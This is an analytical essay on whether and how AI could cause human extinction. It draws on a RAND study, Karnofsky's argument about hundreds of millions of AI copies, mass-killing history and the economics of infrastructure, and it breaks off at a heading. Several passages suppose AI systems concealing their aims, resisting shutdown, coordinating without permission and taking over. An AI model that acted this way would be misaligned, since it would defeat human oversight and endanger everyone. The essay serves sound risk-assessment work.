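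The RAND team could find "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear war. An AI would have to bring about the use of nuclear weapons, and the resulting war would have to kill everyone. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the team thought strict safeguards made the first step impossible "at present", but that this could change if governments brought AI into nuclear decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access. In the Scientific American essay, Vermeer argues that even an AI able to launch every warhead in the world would most likely fail to kill everyone.

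The second barrier matters more for estimating the risk of extinction. If the safeguards weakened, AI would become much more dangerous and hundreds of millions of people might die, but the conclusion about extinction would stay much the same. That conclusion depends on how many people live far from any target and could still find food, and the work on nuclear winter described in the previous section broadly supports it.

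A more recent assessment appears to contradict it. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reported on 17 global threats to health. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) explains that the commission gave two of them, malicious AI and nuclear conflict followed by famine, an "extinction potential" before 2100, although it thought both outcomes improbable.

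Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that the commission had no historical record to model, so it relied instead on expert opinion and a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The tournament included 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the AI specialists put it at 3 percent.

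The two verdicts on nuclear war may be closer than they sound. Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would "probably" leave survivors, and a commission that speaks of a low but non-zero risk could accept that. The difference may come partly from method, since a forecaster can give a small probability to an outcome without knowing how it would happen, but a scenario analyst can report it only after finding a way it could happen. The RAND verdict is more useful for judging how much capability an agent needs, because RAND gives reasons for it.

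The RAND team was less definite about pandemics. It could not determine whether they were a likely extinction risk, and concluded that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Natural plagues have never come close to killing everyone, but the team did not think this ruled out extinction from a deliberate attack. It thought the main obstacle for an attacker would be reaching communities that cut themselves off once they understood the danger. Vermeer's essay calls pandemics a "plausible" extinction threat, which sounds more alarming than the report's wording, though a threat can be plausible without being likely.

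The team separated two cases of climate change. If AI merely sped up the warming that people already cause, survivors could move to the parts of the world that remained habitable. Deliberate interference on an enormous industrial scale could in principle leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in it.

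That last finding suggests that no law of nature prevents a sufficiently powerful and determined agent, whether a machine or a government, from causing human extinction. The hypothesis survived only because the researchers could not say what AI would contribute. Vermeer concludes that people could destroy themselves without AI's help.

The RAND researchers examined the dangers separately, but they recognised that a capable adversary might combine methods. They also noted that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived at first to repopulate. Their conclusion about nuclear war therefore means only that it is unlikely to cause extinction by itself, and it could still contribute to extinction.

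### What an AI would need

In all three scenarios, the team found, extinction was implausible unless somebody was trying to cause it, and even then the attacker would have to overcome major constraints. From the scenarios they derived four things that an AI would need:

1. An objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the key physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
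4. The ability to carry on once there were no people to support it.

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four requirements would fail. An AI that met them all might still fail for some other reason. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. He points out that developers are already building more autonomous systems and have observed AI capable of scheming and deception.

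The list is the closest thing we have to an inventory of the capabilities crucial for extinction. But it is based on three scenarios, so each requirement still needs to be checked against other scenarios.

The argument for requiring **an objective of extinction** is that killing everyone takes sustained effort. An agent with another aim would probably stop once it had achieved it, long before it had killed the last isolated community. This seems right for the three dangers in the study, but the objective need not be the AI's own. According to ABC News, humans oversee and carry out the attack in the report's own pandemic scenario. In that case, AI supplies some of the skill to people who intend the extinction.

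An AI can cause a catastrophe without hostility, so nobody has to want extinction itself. The agent needs only an objective incompatible with human survival and enough persistence to keep pursuing it after people are obviously dying.

The second requirement, control of key physical systems, is the hardest to dispute, because every route to extinction has to pass through the physical world. But "control" is too narrow a word, since an AI could also get enough done through people who operate the systems on its behalf. In the pandemic scenario, the RAND study expected an AI to need either human help or generally capable robots. An AI may therefore need less direct control if it is very persuasive, and less persuasion if it has plenty of machines.

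How much an attacker needs persuasion and concealment depends on the opposition. If people could stop an attack as soon as they noticed it, the attacker would have to hide. Hiding would matter less if people noticed but failed to agree on a response, and an agent that had already overpowered its opponents would not need to hide at all. An AI with willing human accomplices would not need to persuade anyone, but the accomplices would still have to avoid detection. The requirement for both abilities is sound for an AI that is weaker than the societies around it, which is the situation the study mostly covers.

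**Carrying on without people.** The RAND study argues that full extinction would require an AI to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, when nobody was left to maintain the machines it depended on. If the AI stopped working halfway through, some people would survive. The exception is an agent willing to be destroyed, if the harm it has started is enough to kill everyone. An agent that wants to exist afterwards seems to need a way to maintain itself, which the section on infrastructure discusses.

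So none of the four requirements, as the study states them, is necessary in every conceivable case, but each identifies a real obstacle. The list may also be incomplete. Axios gives a partly different list of what AI would have to get much better at before it could cause a catastrophe, including long-term planning and resisting shutdown. The RAND list includes neither, perhaps because the researchers considered them part of the other requirements.

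It is tempting to treat four requirements as four independent hurdles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future AI has a 50 percent chance of meeting each one. If the chances were independent, the probability of meeting all four would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 percent. But if the same advance in AI tends to bring all four together, the probability could be anything up to 50 percent. Some clustering seems likely, because a system that is better at planning and at understanding people would probably be better at persuasion, at concealment and at running machines. The objective is different. Greater ability does not obviously make an AI more likely to aim at extinction, and the study did not try to find out whether it would.

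### Time to respond

The study's other reassuring finding is that threats of this kind would probably develop slowly enough for people to respond. Each scenario requires a long series of steps, many of which people might notice. The study therefore suggests watching for warning signs, mainly that AI is acquiring the capabilities the study lists.

How much comfort this gives depends on when people notice. The useful interval runs from the moment they recognise the threat to the moment when it becomes too late to stop:

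time to respond = time of no return − time of detection.

A slow threat can leave less time to respond than a fast one. A threat that takes ten years to develop and goes unnoticed for nine leaves one year, while a threat that takes two years and is noticed after two months leaves 22 months. This matters because of the third requirement, since the study assumes that a successful attacker would be good at hiding. However, the longer an operation lasts, the more chances people have to discover it.

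The four capabilities also differ in how useful they are as warning signs. Outsiders can observe, at least roughly, how many physical systems run without people and whether AI could keep its own power and machines going. An AI's objectives and its skill at concealment are much harder to observe. An AI that was very good at hiding would presumably hide that skill too, so finding no sign of it is only weak evidence that the AI lacks it.

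Even the visible signs can change abruptly. In a paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND researchers warn that hostile AI might quickly take control of robots already in use. They also believe that existing good practice for computer-connected machines could reduce the danger if applied properly. An assessor should therefore consider how much automated machinery exists and how well its owners protect it, as well as what AI controls today.

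People also need to be able to use the time they have. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which came out nearly three months after the extinction study, called for comprehensive emergency protocols for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. It covers loss of control in general, and most such incidents would fall far short of extinction. But if the protocols still have to be written, a year's warning might allow less than a year of effective action.

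Based on these findings, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research, which would also help against lesser but more certain harms. These measures make sense on almost any view of the risk, since they raise the threshold for every attacker. He also rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, arguing that this is reasonable only for people who care little about AI's benefits.

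That argument is weaker because someone could value the benefits highly and still want to stop if the risk were large enough. The study does not estimate the size of the risk, and its findings about capability are compatible with either stopping or continuing.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

In the month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, published a sharp reply. It welcomed the decision to study capabilities rather than motives, and it found the full report more worrying than Vermeer's essay. But it rejected the conclusion that killing everyone would be very hard for AI. The authors had given no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three dangers that people already knew about. In effect, the reply argued, three researchers had tried to predict the plans of something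 far more intelligent than themselves. (The organisation also argued that an AI could take control first and kill later, which a later section considers.)

The objection identifies a real gap. The hypothesis refers to any tool that an AI might have, and the evidence covers three.

How far the results apply to other dangers depends on how these three were chosen. They are famous because many people consider them the gravest dangers. If even these would probably leave survivors, most lesser dangers would too. But people have spent decades studying them and building defences against them, so defences against an unfamiliar danger might be much weaker. It isn't obvious which consideration is stronger.

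Defenders of the study can answer that a claim about unknown means cannot be tested, because if every route researchers examine is blocked, a believer can always say that the AI would use another. One reader of the Observatory's reply asked why it had not offered a single counterexample. Benthall similarly insists that a claim of risk needs a precisely stated hazard, and that "AI" is not precise enough. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the public argument in 2026, wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity and that specific scenarios were very hard to convey, according to ABC News.

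This is a good reason not to accept the claim merely because nobody has refuted it, but an untestable claim can still be true. Somebody listing the known threats to humanity in 1925 would almost certainly have left out nuclear weapons, which the United States first tested twenty years later. More recently, according to Dockrill, the *Lancet* commission left out asteroid strikes because they are very unlikely this century, and left out another possible danger because nobody has created it yet and its effects are too uncertain to quantify. A reader who saw only the list of threats couldn't tell which omitted danger had been judged unlikely and which had not been estimated at all.

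Asking what any means of extinction would have to achieve also makes the objection partly testable. It would have to affect people on every inhabited continent, including those who live in isolation or take shelter once they learn of the attack. It would have to overcome whatever they did in response, and it would have to start from the materials, machines and energy available to the attacker. The main uncertainty about unknown means is how they would kill. Much more is known about where people live and how much industry there is, and the second and fourth RAND requirements draw on this kind of knowledge. An objector who says that a superintelligence would find a way still has to suppose that it could meet these conditions.

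How much the study should change someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on how much of that risk they already attributed to unknown dangers. In an invented example, two people each put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent. The first attributes 4 percentage points to known dangers and 1 to unknown ones, and the second does the reverse. If both halve their figure for known dangers after reading the study, the first person's estimate falls to 3 percent and the second's to 4.5 percent.

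### How much a failed search shows

Suppose that researchers look for a route to extinction and find none. The value of this result depends on how likely they were to find a route if there was one. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a workable route exists, and let d be the chance that the researchers would find it. If they never mistake a blocked route for a workable one, the probability that a route exists after an unsuccessful search is

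p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p at 30 percent, the result varies a great deal:

| Chance of finding a route that exists | Probability of a route after a failed search |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

For a familiar danger that specialists have studied for decades, d may be high, so the RAND verdict on nuclear war deserves a good deal of weight. A team of three people would have a much lower chance of finding a route among all the things a much more capable agent might attempt, and their failure to find one should barely change anyone's mind.

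Published negative results look stronger than they are, because researchers who found a workable route to extinction would have excellent reasons to keep it secret. The public record will therefore contain more failed searches than successful ones, even if both are common. The RAND study did report one danger that came close to refuting its hypothesis, which suggests that the researchers were not simply looking for reassurance.

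A failed search is stronger evidence when it reveals a physical limit than when the searchers run out of ideas. A chess beginner who can't see how a grandmaster could win has learned very little about the position. But if the grandmaster has only a king left, the beginner can be certain that the grandmaster won't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate however well it is played. Likewise, the parts of the study that hold up best against a more intelligent opponent are those that depend on the attacker's resources.

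## How much coordination and how many resources an agent would need

Killing on a very large scale has always required many people to work for the attacker, and an attacker who set out to kill everyone would be asking them to take part in their own deaths. This is much of the reason no human group has come close to causing extinction.

Past mass killings fall far short of the scale needed for human extinction. According to *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022), organised campaigns of violence against civilians have killed between 80 and 200 million people since 1900. That is about 1 to 2.4 percent of the number now alive, and it took many separate campaigns over more than a century. Reducing today's population to a tenth would take more than 7 billion deaths, and extinction would require about ten such tenfold reductions.

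### How many people took part in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 is a useful case because someone has tried to count the killers. In about 100 days they murdered at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. Estimates of the number of perpetrators used to range from tens of thousands to three million, which would have been every adult in the Hutu majority.

The political scientist Scott Straus arrived at a figure of 175,000 to 210,000. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, describes interviews with 210 prisoners who had pleaded guilty and received sentences, most of them chosen at random. He asked how many people had joined each prisoner's attack and how many localities they had come from. On average, 22 attackers came from each cellule, the smallest unit of local government, and he judged that the genocide had reached 5,852 cellules:

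22 × 5,852 = 128,744.

Because the groups changed from day to day, Straus raised the average to 30 to 35 people per cellule. He then added 10,000 members of the armed forces and militias and reduced the total slightly for districts that saw few attacks. He acknowledges that these adjustments are partly guesswork, but a rough count based on the prison population gives a similar total.

His estimate amounts to 7 or 8 percent of Hutu adults aged 18 to 54, and 14 to 17 percent of the men. Nearly all the perpetrators acted in groups, and only one of the prisoners said he had attacked alone.

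Straus thinks that a small minority of perpetrators probably did most of the killing. The prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. He supposes, for illustration, that 180,000 out of 200,000 perpetrators killed at that rate. They would account for about 126,000 deaths, a quarter of the total, and the other 20,000, made up of soldiers, militia members and especially zealous civilians, would account for the rest. The exact split is doubtful because the prisoners had reasons to understate what they had done.

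People could not cause extinction by seeking out their victims in person this way. The 200,000 perpetrators killed 500,000 people, an average of 2.5 each. At that rate, killing 8.2 billion people would take 3.3 billion perpetrators. Even if all of them were as deadly as Straus's hypothetical 20,000, who would have killed nearly 19 people each, it would take about 440 million. These figures are not a general threshold, because another kind of attack might need far fewer people.

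### What the state contributed

Straus describes research showing that Rwanda's leaders planned the genocide and drove it forward through the state's administration, its propaganda and its militias. The killing closely followed where and when they held power. By Straus's own count, it reached 133 of the country's 145 communes, or districts. Eleven of the other twelve were in rebel hands or a demilitarised zone, and the genocide ended when the rebels took over the government.

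A campaign that depends on a state can't easily reach people outside that state's control. Even the most populous country governs less than a fifth of humanity, and other countries have their own armies and police. Mass killing can also provoke other states to intervene, as Leader Maynard says happened to the Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia in 1979.

Scholars disagree about how much of a society has to take part. Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, finds that a small group of powerful leaders usually provides the impetus for the killing, which often goes ahead without the active support of the wider society. Leader Maynard writes that it generally requires the support or acquiescence of large parts of society over months or years, but recognises that the amount is debatable. Both can be right if most people merely stand aside. Karazsia (2018), in *State-Society Relations in the Making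 of Mass Political Violence, 1900-2015*, sorts perpetrators into four types by how far government and society each participate, so the mass participation seen in Rwanda is only one of several arrangements.

Standing aside makes sense to people who expect the violence to harm only others. If they knew it would harm them too, an attacker would have trouble getting them even to stand aside.

### Obedience and secrecy

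Force is a poor substitute for willing helpers. Leader Maynard reports that in over a century of modern mass killings, only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have killed reluctantly to avoid being killed themselves. Even the most powerful totalitarian regimes relied on a good deal of willing compliance. Force also can't explain the actions of the leaders, who choose to give the orders.

Most perpetrators therefore need reasons, and Leader Maynard finds that these are largely about security. Leaders present the victims as dangerous, guilty of serious crimes and outside the community, and they promise that the violence will bring great benefits later. These justifications depend on there being a community that will be safer once the killing is over. A plan to kill everyone would leave no such community, so its organisers would have to lie about the aim to recruit people in the usual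 way.

The organizers of an attack might well lie about its aim, or might not know themselves where the killing would end. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort imagined catastrophes that kill all or almost all humans by who meant to kill: a state, another institution, individuals, an AI or nobody. They count a case as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only part of the population and almost everyone died as a result. People could take part in such an attack while believing that they were fighting an ordinary war. Attackers would be among their own victims, but this would deter only those who understood what was going to happen.

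Keeping the real aim secret gets harder as more people know it. Suppose each of n people has a chance e of exposing the plan, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is

(1 − e)^n.

If each person who knows about a plot independently has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it, a plot known to 100 people stays secret with a probability of about 90 percent. For 1,000 people the probability is 37 percent, and for 10,000 it is about 0.005 percent. The one in a thousand rate is invented, and real conspirators influence each other, but the calculation illustrates why an organisation big enough to have great resources would struggle to hide such a plan. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide had less need to hide because they ran the state. No one governs the whole world, so a global attacker would not have that advantage.

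### People who would want to destroy humanity

A small group can keep a secret more easily, and all its members could be willing to die. Such people are rare. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, argues that most terrorists would not cause extinction even if they could, because nationalists, separatists and revolutionaries want something for people who will be alive afterwards. Most states have a similar reason not to cause extinction, since a government can't rule a territory that the catastrophe has ruined.

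Torres identifies some exceptions. Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved. Some future ecological extremists might see human extinction as the only way to save the rest of nature, and some individuals want to kill as many people as possible before they die. Torres also includes negative utilitarians, who believe that the ultimate aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view seems to call for the destruction of humanity, because nobody would then be left to suffer. His objection is a problem for the theory, but it is hardly evidence that the people who hold it are dangerous.

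In the later *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) separates what such agents want to achieve from why they want it. They may aim to kill a large part of the population, destroy civilization, set off worldwide violence or cause extinction, and many have only one of these as their ultimate goal. Counting all of them as seeking extinction would therefore overstate the number who do. Torres also discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which instead starts from the question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. Torres thinks researchers need both approaches.

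An accident requires no wish to destroy anything. Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have access to a button that would cause total destruction, and each has a 1 percent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them presses it is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993.

With 50 such people the chance would be about 40 percent, and with five it would be about 5 percent. Limiting access therefore greatly reduces the risk, even if everyone who has it is well-meaning. But the example assumes the hardest part, that a single person could kill everyone.

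### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considered what would follow if technology gave many people great destructive power. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this Bostrom means a world with three features:

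- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

A technology could make the world vulnerable to lone actors in two ways. It could make moderate harm extremely easy, so that a great many people caused it, or it could make extreme harm moderately easy, so that a single success was enough. In both cases the danger depends on the expected number of people who are both able and willing:

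people able × share willing.

Suppose one person in a million is willing to cause human extinction. If everyone alive were able to, 8,200 people would be both willing and able. If only 10,000 people were able, and they were as likely to be willing as anyone else, the expected number would be 0.01, so there would be a 99 percent chance that nobody was both. In this example, humanity is safe because few people have the ability, and it would lose that safety if the ability spread, even if nobody became more malicious.

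Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His definition of devastation, which is far weaker than extinction, covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is 1.2 billion people, so about 7 billion would remain.

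Bostrom mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, but the reasoning doesn't transfer easily to it. Thousands of people who each caused moderate harm could together ruin civilization, but they would have little reason to attack remote communities. The destruction might also limit itself. In one of Bostrom's imagined histories, it perhaps ends when society is too reduced for anyone to make the weapons. Lone actors could cause extinction only if a single act could reach almost everyone, which the hypothesis as Bostrom defines it doesn't require.

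### Is the number of people needed falling?

Machines replace labour, and published knowledge replaces some training, so a few people can now do things that once took an organisation. AI could supply expertise to people who never studied a subject. If one participant were enough, obedience and secrecy would hardly matter, because a lone attacker needs nobody's cooperation and has no accomplice who might talk.

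But much practical skill is tacit: people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. Money, equipment and access are also scarce, and institutions can keep them scarce. Nuclear weapons are the best example of how long this can last. Bostrom points out that more than seventy years after their first use, only nine states had them, and nobody believed a non-state group had ever had one. He partly credits treaties, but he also thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. If he is right, we can learn little from this example about the next technology.

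The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to small groups, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance. He makes both points in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to Bostrom's paper written before it appeared in a journal.

Defences improve as well, and there seems to be no general law that progress consistently favours attackers or defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a review in which Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens in various military settings as investment grows. The results varied a great deal, and some technologies probably favoured the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats the question as open, partly because AI tools built for defenders may help attackers too.

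*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) presents a pessimistic assessment of relying on better defences because they would have to work in every relevant domain, against all weapons of mass destruction. That objection is fair if the goal is to prevent any catastrophe. Preventing extinction requires less, because a defence only has to keep enough people alive somewhere to repopulate. But it would have to do so in every serious attempt, for as long as people or machines kept trying.

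### Hundreds of millions of copies

An AI system might not need to recruit anyone, because it could run more copies of itself. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems about as capable as people could defeat humanity through greater numbers and resources alone, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that outwits us.

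His figures rest on the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing than running it for a short time. He imagines an AI, developed around 2036, that can do more or less any intellectual job a person could do from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Whoever had the computers to train it could then use the same amount of computing to run copies for a total of

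10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

which is about 300 million years. That would be enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the number of people at Google or Intel (over 1,000 times as many), in the United States armed forces (over 100 times) and in the world's working-age population (5 to 10 percent). The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, so he thinks the number could quickly reach billions.

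The result depends heavily on how much computing it takes to train the AI and to run each copy. Karnofsky based both figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra, but his figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Replacing only that figure with the central estimate reduces the number of copies to about 30 million, though Karnofsky notes that using the central estimates for both would give more copies than he assumed. If someone found a way to train such an AI with a thousandth of the computing, and running each copy still took the same amount, the same calculation would give only about 300,000 copies. A breakthrough that brought human-level AI sooner could therefore mean fewer copies at first.

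More recent estimates are based on actual hardware. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI calculated that companies like OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could already do, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. A year later, a report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. These totals cover hardware with many owners, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so one developer's copies could not count on having all of it. Even so, Karnofsky's numbers no longer look far-fetched, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year.

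The assumption about ability is further from being met. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A hundred million agents may do an immense amount of work and still fail at an operation that requires an ability they lack.

### Would the copies share an aim?

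Karnofsky assumes that AI systems "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity" and asks what would happen then, deliberately leaving aside whether they would do so. His conclusion is only as likely as this assumption, which people disagree about most.

Copies of one model come from the same training, so if one copy would join such a plan, others in the same position probably would too. The formula above assumes that each participant decides independently. If all the copies would make the same choice, the chance that none of them exposes the plan is 1 − e, however many there are. With e at one in a thousand, a million such copies would have a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the secret, while a million independent people would have practically no chance.

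But similarity between copies also helps the defenders. If one copy would report the plan, the others would too, and a test that caught one would probably catch them all.

Copies of the same program don't always have the same goal. When two copies of a chess program play each other, each tries to win for its own side. Similarly, copies of an AI that work for rival companies might each try to complete their own assignment. Copies are more likely to cooperate if they all want the same outcome for the world than if each wants to succeed at its own task. They also receive different instructions and information, which could lead them to different conclusions even if they began alike. AI agents did coordinate without permission in July 2026, in an incident that a later section describes, so such coordination is possible, but a lasting common plan against humanity would require much more of it.

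Karnofsky also answers the objection that rival companies and governments would all have AI, so none of them could bring down civilization. He replies that this balance of power would not help if the AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. That seems right, but it assumes even more coordination, because systems from different developers would have to join forces without having the same training. If a third of 300 million copies turned hostile and the rest stayed loyal, the loyal copies would outnumber the attackers two to one, even without counting humans.

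### How would they act physically?

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so extinction is only one possible result. His argument gives good reason to think that a takeover would not require superintelligence, but a population of AI systems that could contain humanity might be unable to kill everyone, or have no reason to.

The copies would also have no bodies. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who could reach Earth only through the Internet, and he thinks they would be a serious threat. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat a robotic body as one way of affecting the world, alongside software, organisations and human operators. They add that the physical consequences depend on which actions a system's connections permit and how people have limited them.

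An AI that works through people still depends on helpers who may refuse, make mistakes or talk, although helpers who don't know the purpose have less reason to refuse. An AI that works through machines is limited by how many machines there are. If a hundred million copies shared ten thousand robots, they could do a vast amount of planning, but only as much physical work as ten thousand robots can do. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would outnumber the perpetrators in Rwanda by about 1,500 to one, but the perpetrators were physically present. The copies could plan how to build more machines, but building them would take factories, energy and time.

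Sienicki and Sienicki consider a possible exception, in which a single action starts failures that spread by themselves through systems that already depend on each other. The AI would not have to stay active. They insist that anyone who proposes this must explain what the action is, how the failures spread and why the barriers don't stop them. This scenario also supports claims about collapse better than claims about extinction.

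### Comparing a state, a small group and an AI system

Sienicki and Sienicki bring these considerations together in an expression for effective power, meaning what an AI system can actually bring about in the world:

P_effective = F(c, a, r, d, k; η).

Here c stands for the relevant cognitive abilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources and d for delegated authority. The letter k stands for coordination, including links through which one system's actions affect others, and η for the surroundings, such as institutions and controls. The function F has no specified form, so nobody can use it to calculate a threshold. An agent may be powerful without having every factor, and more of one factor doesn't always mean more danger, since better coordination, for example, can also strengthen oversight.

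The expression was designed for AI, but it also works as a checklist for comparing kinds of agent. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Factor | A state | A small group | Many copies of an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Specialists in every field | Limited to what its members know or can learn | Potentially expert in most fields, but uneven today |
| Autonomy | Leaders decide freely, but subordinates can refuse | High | Depends on what people allow and can enforce |
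| Resources | Very large | Small | A great deal of computing, but few machines of its own |
| Authority | Wide at home, little abroad | Almost none | Whatever people delegate, which may grow |
| Coordination | Millions of people, if enough are willing | Close, but among few people | Potentially millions of copies, if they share an aim |
| Surroundings | Rival states and its own population | Police and intelligence services | Human oversight and other AI systems |

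States have most of the means to kill a population, but they need living people to govern, and they depend on subordinates who want to survive. A small group may consist entirely of people who are willing to die, but it lacks resources and authority, and would probably lose its unity and secrecy if it grew large enough to get them. So far, the most powerful agents have had the least reason to kill everyone. An AI system might not follow this pattern, because it could add copies of itself without having to persuade each one to take part.

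An agent's weak points are resources and authority, which depend partly on human decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish what an agent is permitted to do from what it can cause. It may have more technical access than its owners intended, or influence the person who makes the decision. Requiring a human to approve each action offers little protection if that person has no time to examine it or no practical way to refuse.

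An agent can also fit more than one column. A small group that used AI would gain expertise, but not necessarily resources or authority. A state that replaced its soldiers and officials with AI would depend much less on the cooperation that regimes have needed in the past, even if the AI had no aims of its own. Losing this check would make mass killing and the seizure of power easier, but it wouldn't give the state's leaders a reason to cause extinction, because they would still want to live and to have people to rule.

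## Whether killing a population means losing the infrastructure

The last of the RAND study's four requirements was that an AI be able to carry on once there were no people to support it. Whether it could depends on infrastructure, meaning the power stations, factories, networks and machines that an agent relies on. Populations have died in the past while their infrastructure stayed standing. At present, though, infrastructure left standing would not keep working without people, because people run it.

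### Property after the Black Death and the Rwandan genocide

The historian James Belich argues that the fourteenth-century Black Death left the material world untouched. According to Gavi's *Book Review* of his work, he writes that it "doubled the average amount per person of everything", from horses to housing. By contrast, fire, flood and war destroy property as well as people, as the London Review of Books' *Blame the Gerbils* points out, and famine makes people eat their seed corn and their animals.

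Interest rates show the same contrast. Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2020), in *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics?*, studied 19 pandemics since the fourteenth century that each killed more than 100,000 people. Twenty years after a pandemic, Europe's natural rate of interest (roughly, the return on safe assets once short-term swings are removed) was about 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Land and equipment survived but workers were scarce, so there was less need for new investment. Rates followed a very different pattern after wars, because wars also destroy capital. Jordà, Singh and Taylor also cite estimates that the Black Death cut England's labour supply by 25 to 40 percent and roughly doubled real wages.

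A textbook formula shows why survivors can end up richer and why this can't continue all the way to extinction. Let K be capital, such as land, buildings and tools, and let L be labour. Output is then

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

In a Cobb-Douglas model with a labor exponent of 2/3, which is conventional for modern economies, if half the people die and all the capital survives, output falls to 0.5^(2/3), or 63 percent of its old level. Half as many people share it, so each gets 26 percent more. But if labor falls to zero, output is zero, however much capital is left. A different positive exponent would change the percentages, but output without labor would still be zero.

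Even a partial loss of labour does more damage than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *The World the Plague Made* (2022) objects to Belich's arithmetic on the grounds that losing up to half the people also disrupts the ability to use what is left. People who lived through the plague described this disruption in accounts collected in UW–Milwaukee's *The Black Death in the British Isles*. Henry Knighton, a canon in Leicester, wrote that sheep and cattle wandered through the crops with nobody to drive them, and that many crops perished because nobody could gather them. William Dene, a monk at Rochester, wrote that more than a third of the land in the realm lay idle and that buildings on the bishop's manors were decaying. Such chroniclers sometimes exaggerated (one thought that scarcely one person in ten survived), but they had little reason to invent unharvested fields.

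Hodler (2019) estimates that Rwanda's output fell by 58 percent in 1994, and that output per head fell by about 31 percent after allowing for 800,000 deaths and roughly two million people who fled. Those figures imply that the population shrank by about 39 percent, so the textbook formula predicts that output per head should have risen by 18 percent. The formula leaves out terror, flight and damage from the civil war, which in the first year mattered more than the extra land.

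Researchers disagree about the later economic effects. *The Legacy of Political Mass Killings* (2013) compares villages by how much they received of the radio broadcasts inciting the killings. Six years afterwards, households in villages where the broadcasts had led to more violence owned more land, livestock and durable goods, probably because property had passed from the dead to the living. *The Impact of Armed Conflict on Economic Performance* (2012) finds instead that places with more intense conflict still lagged in consumption after six years. It covers the civil war as well as the genocide and finds that recovery depended on the form of violence, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

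In all these cases, there were still people who knew how to use what the dead had left. A Rwandan farm could pass to a neighbour, and an English field could lie idle for a few years until somebody ploughed it. An extinction would leave nobody to take over the farm or plough the field, so the historical evidence can't settle the second question.

### An AI that kills everyone may doom itself

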